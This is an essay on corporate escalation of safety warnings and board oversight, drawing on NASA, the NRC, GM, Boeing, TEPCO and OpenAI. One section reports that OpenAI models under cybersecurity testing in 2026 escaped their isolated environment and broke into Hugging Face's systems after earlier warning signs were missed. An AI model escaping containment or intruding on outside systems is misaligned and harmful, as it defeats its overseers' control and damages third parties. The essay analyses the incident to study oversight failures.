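OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design safeguards. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) both quote a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

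The two accounts agree on much of what changed. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI described leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, now concentrates on AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree on whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

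Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. Specialists may well assess their own areas better, but someone still has to judge the total risk. Under OpenAI's description, that person would be Jain. Even before the change, Stelling and colleagues had found that no developer's framework set up a central function to coordinate all of its risk management.

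An earlier change in the reporting line may matter more. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president responsible for research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

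Chen has a point, because a reviewer who first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except ask for a delay, while one who follows its training may be able to suggest an easier change. However, when the people who build a model and the people who review it share a boss, that boss can settle their disagreements without anyone more senior hearing about them. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's results favour a reporting line to the board, although they come from banks.

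OpenAI continued to review its models after the reorganisation. In August and September, it applied its highest cybersecurity threshold to Astra and paused part of the work. It is too early to tell whether reviewers under the new structure will object as readily as before when a launch is at stake.

### Signs that a review can only advise

Second-line reviewers normally advise, and an executive may have good reasons to reject their advice. The problem is a review that management can ignore at no cost, without delay, explanation or anyone senior finding out. A director or an investigator can look for several signs of this:

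- The company announces the launch date before the review starts, so reviewers can ask only for changes that fit the schedule.
- Only a failed test can stop a launch. Experienced testers who notice something wrong, as they did with GPT-4o, have to prove it first.
- Management rejects a proposal without writing down who decided and why. Staff then learn of the decision second-hand, as Meta's employees apparently did.
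- Reviewers need permission from the executive they disagree with before they can go to the board.
- That executive also sets their pay and budget, or can reorganise their team.

The last sign is common and proves little by itself, since most employees report to someone with commercial goals. It is more worrying alongside the others. A reviewer whose boss wants the launch can still be effective if the company records every override and the board reads those records.

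A review's history is better evidence of its influence than its written powers. A company should be able to name launches that its reviewers delayed, restricted or stopped. A long run of approvals doesn't prove that the review is a formality, because product teams may fix problems early when they expect serious questions. In that case, drafts and test reports should show the product changing between the first review and the final approval. If the released products nearly always match the plans the reviewers received, the reviewers probably have little influence.

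## Carrying a warning up to the people who decide

A reviewer's objection can change a launch only if it reaches someone with the authority to delay it. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. In a large company, a concern may go through several managers, any of whom can soften or stop it. Suppose a serious warning has to go through four fairly conscientious managers, each of whom passes on such warnings 80% of the time. It will reach the top only 41% of the time. A second, independent route with the same odds would raise that to 65%.

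A working escalation path therefore gives staff more than one way to raise a concern. It also specifies who receives the concern, sets a deadline for a written answer, lets employees appeal a refusal, and protects them from retaliation. NASA has published an unusually detailed procedure of this kind.

### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA reformed its checks on projects after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew in 2003. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, written for the 2007 version of the procedure, explains that in some notable cases dissenting views had not reached the right decision-makers. Under NASA's current Formal Dissent process (NASA, 2023), a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a dissent.

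We can follow the steps with the invented developer, whose executive has refused to buy the $160 million monitoring system:

1. A safety researcher asks the company to record the objection as a formal dissent.
2. The researcher and the executive together write down the facts they agree on, such as the 5% chance of an incident, and then their separate reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the dispute together to the next manager up. In the 2007 version, the manager above that one also receives notice.
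4. The manager decides. The 2007 version requires a written decision, which goes to the dissenter and into the project's permanent record.
5. If the researcher is still not satisfied, the dispute goes up another level, and so on to the head of the agency. Anyone who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

The joint statement is probably the most useful part, because an executive who has to agree on the facts with the engineer can't easily change "5%" to "low likelihood" when passing the warning up. According to NASA, other programmes that used this approach found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and often clearer, which helped the two sides settle it before it went further. The early notice to a more senior manager makes it harder for the manager in between to hide the dispute.

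NASA also gives dissenters a route outside the project's management. Its "technical authorities" are specialists in engineering, safety and medicine whose funding does not come from the projects they oversee. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a training presentation at one NASA centre, says these specialists should seek out people who disagree with a decision, help them gather data and follow the dissent until it is resolved. Both the specialists and the people who would face the danger must formally agree before a manager accepts a safety risk.

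NASA's procedure has gaps, though. It calls for a "timely" decision but sets no deadline. It also requires a dissent to have a clear and sound rationale, which would exclude a worry like that of the testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off. And it depends on an employee being willing to file a dissent. Hyde and colleagues describe projects in which managers have accepted a technical risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody files a dissent that would force a resolution.

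The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2023), which regulates nuclear power, has a similar programme for its own staff and contractors, with target deadlines.

| Element | NASA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the concern | A technical authority helps; the next manager up decides | A panel of knowledgeable staff reviews it; a senior official decides |
| Deadline | None stated | 135 business days, and 77 more for an appeal |
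| Reply | An explanation to the dissenter and to higher managers | A decision with reasons |
| Next level | Each level up to the Administrator | The agency's top manager or the commissioners |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden; managers can refer complaints to the Inspector General |

The NRC's deadlines add up to about 42 weeks. An AI developer that had the same deadlines and released a major model every 110 days could release two more before it answered a warning. The NRC can act at once on an immediate danger and has added a faster process for some cases. An AI developer would need deadlines of a few days for a dispute about a launch and a few hours for a model misbehaving in a test.

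There is little evidence that such channels often change decisions. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of US agencies by a watchdog group, found few public cases in which a channel had led to a change or serious reconsideration. Successes may be less visible than failures, because there is no dispute to report when a manager gives way early. But NASA's record shows that having a procedure is not enough. In February 2026 the agency published its findings on the troubled 2024 crewed test of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, called the failures of decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware faults, Scientific American reports.

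### The General Motors ignition switch

At General Motors (GM), a warning circulated for about ten years before the company acted on it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004, turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. It attributed more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths to the switches, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

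GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people. He told the Senate that engineers knew about the stalls from the start but did not consider them a safety issue (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience", according to his report, as quoted by GM Authority (2014).

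That classification determined how the company handled the warning. The company has to decide how quickly to fix a dangerous fault, but it will repair an annoyance only if the repair is worth the money. Two committees considered the switch. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), one included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that they would notice when a fault in one part affected another. It was the group most likely to think of the airbags. In March 2005 it received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

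GM decided that the "tooling cost and piece prices are too high" and that no solution was an "acceptable business case". A member of Congress read both phrases aloud at a U.S. House hearing in April 2014. When an engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006, it added 90 cents to the price of the part and about $400,000 in tooling, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). For a million new cars, the total would be $1.3 million. Replacing the switches in cars already on the road would have cost much more.

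DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no cover-up and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost. Valukas thought the committees concentrated on cost because they did not realise they were dealing with a safety defect.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that he had left out a May 2004 decision by GM's senior recall committees. After a long dispute with the regulator, they had agreed to recall some other vehicles for stalling alone. So the company had already accepted that a stall could be a safety defect even if the airbags worked. The Cobalt engineers may not have heard of the decision. If they had not, this is another example of knowledge that stayed in one part of the company.

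Several other things kept the warning from getting through:

- **Wrong information in the files.** A GM chronology that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published shows that staff closed an October 2004 problem report without action because the part "met requirements". Valukas found that the switch was far below GM's specification. The engineer who had approved it did not tell investigators, and when he authorised the stronger version he kept the same part number. For years, investigators could not understand why later cars had fewer accidents.
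- **No identifiable decision-maker.** Valukas wrote that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not establish who had decided anything, as Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.
- **Agreement without action.** Staff had a name for this, the "GM nod". As The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes it, everyone in a meeting would nod at a plan, leave the room and do nothing.

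In February 2005, GM told its dealers that the engine could stall and that they should advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. It sent nothing to the customers, who had the most to lose. Barra and other top officials knew few details of the defect, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The directors reportedly never received the internal reports on the switch, although Huddleston (2014), in *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle*, bases this on an anonymous source in *The Wall Street Journal*.

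People outside GM had connected the switch to the airbags by 2007. In 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took an old and a new switch apart and found the difference between them. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

The case combines two of the situations that look alike from outside. Staff knew of a danger that no senior decider had heard of, and committees that knew of the stalls never made a clear decision about them. A procedure like NASA's would have helped with the committees, because someone would have had to sign a refusal and give reasons. It might not have corrected the classification, because people don't file dissents about problems they consider a nuisance. A company therefore also needs someone outside the project to check the faults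 that staff have labelled harmless.

### Why employees say nothing

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argued that silence is often a feature of the whole organisation. Managers dislike negative feedback, and many believe that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, so they centralise decisions and provide few ways to object. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional jobs. They found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their boss, most often because they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers.

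Employees may also censor themselves when nobody has threatened them. In interviews at a large technology company, Detert and Edmondson (2011, *Implicit Voice Theories*) found that staff followed unwritten rules they had rarely tested. For example, they believed they should not speak up without solid data or a solution, embarrass the boss in public, or go over the boss's head. In follow-up surveys, the more strongly people held such beliefs, the less they spoke up. NASA's demand for a well-supported argument could reinforce the rule about solid data, so it makes sense to have an easier way to raise an early doubt.

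Managers' behaviour seems to affect whether employees speak up. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more if they thought their manager was open to ideas, largely because they felt safer doing so. The survey cannot fully rule out the reverse, that people who speak up a lot come to see their managers as more open.

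Employees also have poor incentives to raise an alarm. They risk losing a promotion or a friendship at work, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about it. The same mismatch leads companies to decline mitigations, and a company can reduce it by making it safer to speak up.

### Whether more reports are a bad sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies with more internal reports from employees later had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller fines and settlements, allowing for size and other differences. The study used more than a million reports that employees of listed US companies had made through hotlines and websites run by one provider, NAVEX Global. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the following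 three years. A director who takes many internal complaints as a sign that the company is in trouble may therefore be mistaken.

One explanation is that managers learned of problems early enough to fix them. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Either way, a board should worry if a large workforce files very few reports. But the study measures costs the company itself had to pay, so it is weaker evidence about harms like DuPont's pollution, which stayed out of court for decades. Most hotline reports also concern ordinary workplace matters that have little in common with the risks of an AI model.

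### OpenAI's warnings in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff had seen signs of trouble beforehand, and two employees had reportedly complained to executives about monitoring. This account comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a *New York Times* story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

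| When | What people knew and did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees email top executives that OpenAI is not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answer that the tests must move fast so that the models come out on time. | Anonymous employees; reporters saw messages |
| Late May | An internal team sees models doing things in a test environment that the rules do not allow. | OpenAI |
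| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | OpenAI |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders find a serious compromise and take the affected system offline. Tests resume on 7 July. | OpenAI |
| 8 to 13 July | Models reach the internet and then break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. OpenAI contacts it as a worried customer, finds on 20 July that its own models were probably responsible, and says so publicly the next day. | OpenAI |

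The May observation and the June alert were signs of the same problem, but different people dealt with them. OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of what the models had been doing was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This is close to the second of the four situations, in which some staff know of a risk but nobody who could act on it knows.

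The decision on 27 June was also a risk acceptance, made by whoever was on call. Stopping one test for a day would have done OpenAI little harm. The staff could not judge the risk of letting it continue, because they apparently did not know about the earlier observation. Under a better rule, the test would stop whenever a model appeared to have got past its restrictions, a named executive would be told within hours, and only that person could restart it.

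If the account of the employees' emails is right, however, executives heard a specific concern and put the release date first, which is a deliberate acceptance of the risk. This part of the story is less certain because the employees are anonymous, Frenkel and colleagues do not quote the executives' answer, and the claim that OpenAI added no new security measures afterwards comes from the employees. The employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If so, it matters who received the emails, which the story does not specify.

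After the breach, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its products on records of what the models had done, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had not used this system on the tests, where it would probably have given a much earlier warning. It is unclear whether the employees had asked for it. An earlier warning might not have prevented the breach, because a flag helps only if someone acts on it, and the test continued after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

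OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that the same sentence in the company's shorter blog post uses "should have" instead. OpenAI admits a mistake only in the blog post's wording. It also said it was centralising its incident response and separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests.

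Outside reviewers did not determine what went wrong with the early warnings. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The May and June signals, the on-call decision and the employees' emails came before that period.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the *Times* that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. OpenAI later paused some training and withheld a model.

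The story, which DT Next reprinted in full, also describes, this time with named sources, how OpenAI handled warnings from outside. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. He said that the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted friends at the company, who responded quickly. If reports get attention only when the sender has friends at a company, the company will miss most warnings from outside.

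### When leaders refuse for other reasons

Companies sometimes reject a warning for reasons that have little to do with money or release dates. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier for descriptions of violence, and that some employees had urged the company to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police. It said it refers cases only when it sees a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone, and it had not seen one. It also said that reporting too readily can harm users and their privacy.

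The staff's warning evidently reached people who could decide, so the escalation path worked to that extent. The dispute is about the acceptance criterion. A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also send the police to many people who were only writing fiction or venting. OpenAI made this trade-off largely by itself, on behalf of people who did not know about the decision.

### What staff feared in November 2026

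By late 2026, the disagreement inside AI companies went beyond any one test. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees of several developers said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

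An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited a recent model whose early training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

All of the sources are anonymous, and some do not work at either company. We cannot tell from two dozen people what share of several thousand employees agree with them. Still, both companies responded by describing what they were doing about the risks, and according to Mills's account of their replies, neither denied that such debates were taking place. It would be more useful to know whether these employees had raised their fears internally first, and what answer they got.

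### What the law gives AI staff

Until recently, an AI researcher who warned about a danger had little legal protection unless the company was breaking a law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling anyone except the company. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had ended a practice under which departing staff risked losing their shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

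California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and partly fills the gap. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

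- provide a channel through which these employees can report anonymously;
- send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken;
- share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone whom a report accuses.

The Californian rules are stronger than NASA's procedure on anonymity and on getting information to the board. They are weaker on how the company must respond, because it has to send the employee updates but does not have to give a reasoned decision, and the employee has no right to appeal.

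The rules are also slow for a fast-moving danger. Suppose an OpenAI employee had used the channel in late May 2026 to report what the internal team had seen. The first update would have been due in late June, and the directors might not have heard until late August, after the breach began on 8 July. A quarterly report helps a board notice a pattern of ignored warnings, but urgent cases need a separate route.

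The protection also covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many of the engineers and product staff who might notice a problem. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone who complained that tests lacked monitoring might struggle to show a danger that large. It would probably be easier to argue that the company was breaking its own published safety framework, since the act requires large developers to follow theirs.

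U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a security vulnerability or a substantial danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law, and employers could not remove this protection by contract. Without such a law, federal law protects staff only if their safety concern fits a statute written for another purpose. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected when they report fraud against shareholders. A researcher there who believed the company had misled investors about a model's safety might qualify, but one who only thought the model was too dangerous would not. Some proposals would also pay whistleblowers rewards.

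Legal rights and internal channels help only if staff know about and trust them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it rated to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy lets outsiders check who receives a report and what happens next, though the events of 2026 suggest that it does not guarantee a good response. The NRC went further by using staff surveys, comments from people who had filed dissents, and a 2018 study of reprisals to revise its dissent programme in 2023. An AI developer could ask its staff whether they know where to take a concern, whether they would use that channel, and what happened the last time they did.

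## What the board has to do about a known risk

The board of directors is the highest body a warning can reach inside a company, and the only one that can overrule the chief executive. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and most other large US companies are incorporated, directors must try in good faith to find out about the most serious risks and must respond to what they learn. They may then decide to accept a risk, even one that falls mainly on other people, as long as the company breaks no law.

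### The duty to find out

The modern duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen, of Delaware's specialist business court, wrote that directors must make sure the company has a system for bringing problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), about a bank that had not reported suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag. A red flag is information that should alert them to serious harm or lawbreaking.

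Under either half of the test, directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. Any damages go to the company, because the shareholders sue on its behalf. People hurt by the company's product have to bring their own cases.

Judges dismissed almost all of these suits until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying test reports but passed on only good news. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a real effort to monitor a risk that is "mission critical", meaning central to what the company does. The company's compliance with the food regulator's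 rules did not show that its board had made that effort.

In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty to officers, the executives who run the company. He ruled that officers must watch for red flags within their own areas and report them upwards. A head of safety who hid a dangerous test result from the chief executive and the board could be liable, though shareholders would again have to prove bad faith.

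### Lawful risks and broken laws

Two other Delaware cases matter most for a company that chooses not to mitigate a known risk. In one, Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors after the 2008 financial crisis for ignoring signs that the market for risky mortgages was collapsing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in 2009. He reasoned that the duty of oversight exists to catch wrongdoing, and that a judge should not use hindsight to decide how much business risk a bank should have taken.

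The other case followed an explosion in 2010 that killed 29 miners at a coal mine owned by Massey Energy, which had a long record of safety violations. Then-Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote in 2011 that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law. It makes no difference if the fines are smaller than the savings. (He nevertheless refused to block the sale of Massey, which was what the shareholders had asked for.)

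If the hypothetical developer launches without the $160 million monitoring system, its board's legal position depends on what the directors knew and whether any law required the system.

| What the board did | Likely position in Delaware |
|---|---|
| Read the estimate and the price, and declined the system, which no law required | Protected, as in Citigroup |
| Knew that launching without the system was illegal, and approved the launch because delay would cost more than the fine | Bad faith, as in Massey |
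| Never arranged to hear about dangerous behaviour by the company's models | Exposed to a claim like the one in Marchand |
| Received reports of serious incidents and knowingly did nothing | Exposed to a claim that it ignored red flags |

The law protects the fully informed board that declines the system, even though outsiders would suffer 90% of the damage. Shareholders have little to complain about, since the decision leaves their company $120 million better off on average. If the incident happened and cost the company $1 billion, a judge would still ask only whether the directors had decided in good faith.

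Legislation can move the same decision from the table's first row to its second. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a board that knowingly approved a launch at 5% under a framework with a 2% limit would be choosing to break the law. Directors therefore have a good reason to respect a clear limit, but the company also has a reason to publish a vague one.

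It is less settled whether directors must monitor a danger that no law covers. Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's 737 MAX were regulated products, but until recently few laws dealt specifically with the dangers of frontier AI models.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a fuel-efficient aircraft that quickly took business from Boeing's ageing 737. Boeing could design a new plane, which might take ten years, or put larger engines on the 737 in six. Its board chose the larger engines in August 2011. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling on whether shareholders could sue the directors, describes what followed. A judge has to accept the shareholders' version of events at that stage of a case, so the details are allegations, although they draw on some 44,100 internal documents.

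Three people who attended the August meeting said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about engine options, staff, the schedule and penalties in customer contracts. They then let the chief executive settle the final design without coming back to them.

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to qualify for the 737 MAX with a course on a tablet. Training in a flight simulator would have cost airlines more and made the plane less competitive with the A320neo. To avoid simulator training, Boeing had to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the two planes were very similar. But the MAX's engines sat differently on the wings and tended to tilt the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. After a change in 2016, a high reading from a single sensor, which measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air, was enough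 to trigger MCAS.

Boeing's managers and engineers had several chances to make this safer:

- In 2013, engineers proposed a feature from another Boeing plane that could detect a false reading from the sensor. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training.
- Internal studies found that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four.
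- An alert that was supposed to warn pilots about a faulty sensor worked only if the airline had bought an optional display for $80,000. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.
- The Indonesian airline Lion Air asked for simulator training. Boeing persuaded it that a computer course was enough.

The directors had almost no way of hearing about any of this. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. Middle managers dealt with safety complaints from staff, and there was no procedure for passing those complaints to the board. In 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory warned that he had seen military operations shut down over far smaller safety problems. The head of the 737 programme replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization".

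On 29 October 2018, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated that the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software, and Boeing's analysis gave the same result. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 132 days was between 11% and 17%. Boeing kept the planes flying while it worked on a fix.

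Nothing in Zurn's account suggests that directors saw this estimate. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them a week after the crash, in a half-page note telling them the fleet was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional, and nobody kept minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters, and five more for a list of eight items, including delays in MAX deliveries. In February 2019, they decided to postpone any investigation of their own. On 10 March, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people.

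The board created a committee on aircraft safety in April. At its meeting later that month, it spent over two hours on the 737 MAX and examined MCAS critically for the first time.

In September 2021, Zurn allowed the main claims against the directors to go ahead under both halves of the Caremark test. The board had made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring aircraft safety, and it had then ignored the red flag raised by the first crash. The directors said they had monitored the FAA's certification of the plane, but Zurn replied that they had done so to track the schedule and expected revenue. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue those officers.

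The directors settled that November for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. They admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for staff concerns and a director with aviation safety experience.

The suit was strong because the directors apparently knew so little. If they had heard the engineers' proposal in 2013 and rejected it as too expensive, the passengers would have been no safer, but the shareholders would have had a much weaker case, provided Boeing was honest with the FAA.

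### TEPCO and the Fukushima tsunami

Executives at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) heard about the tsunami danger to their Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2002, a Japanese government research body warned that an earthquake could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used this assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further instead of ordering new defences. The study was unfinished when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

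Forty-eight shareholders sued. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion, Fortune (2022) reported. The judges found that the four had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision and rejected the shareholders' attempt to raise their claim to 23.4 trillion yen (Courts of Japan).

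The two courts disagreed mainly about how reliable a warning must be before executives have to act on it. According to Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the District Court considered the 2002 assessment scientifically credible. It also held that people who run a nuclear plant have a stricter duty of care because an accident could be so destructive. The High Court gave more weight to earthquake scientists' doubts and to the assessment's absence from other government bodies' disaster plans. It found that the tsunami was not foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). It also found that the predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, as quoted in MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

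Hamabe, a law professor, prefers the District Court's approach. He argues that the executives had the information and went looking for other experts whose opinions would justify a delay. He fears directors will learn from the High Court's approach that they can neglect precautions without consequences. The High Court did suggest that directors might be liable if a similar accident happened again.

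A rough calculation supports the District Court. The 2002 assessment gave about a 6% chance of such an earthquake striking any particular stretch of the trench within 30 years. If every such earthquake flooded the plant and caused 13.3 trillion yen of damage, the expected damage would be about 800 billion yen. An executive who thought the assessment had only one chance in ten of being right should still have expected 80 billion yen of damage, enough to justify some cheap precautions while the experts argued. A sea wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready by 2011, but the District Court found that waterproofing the main buildings and equipment rooms could have prevented the disaster. But the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the kind in the assessment, which makes it harder to say what precautions against the predicted wave would have achieved.

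The shareholders appealed to Japan's Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. CNIC's *News Watch* reports that the court had already upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges in March 2025. TEPCO itself has to compensate people who had to leave their homes. In January 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine of their lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, leaving in place earlier orders for the company to pay.

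Under Delaware law, TEPCO's executives would probably have been in a stronger position than Boeing's directors, because they had received the warning, considered it and asked for expert advice. Unless a law required TEPCO to build the defences immediately, a judge would probably have treated the delay as a business decision like Citigroup's. But waiting left people near the plant exposed to a danger they knew much less about than TEPCO did.

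### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Directors of public benefit corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

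A board with this status could buy the hypothetical monitoring system to protect outsiders, and say so openly, even if shareholders lost money. Directors of an ordinary company could often buy it too, but they would have to argue that it would help shareholders in the long run, perhaps by protecting the company's reputation.

However, the status does not require the board to buy the system. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed, have no personal interest in it and reach a result that some sensible person could approve. The people affected by the company's conduct cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and at a large listed company those who sue must together own shares worth at least $2 million. So in practice, the outcome depends mostly on who chooses the directors.

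### Who controls the boards of AI developers

| Developer | Who can block a launch | What they must be told | Known use of the power |
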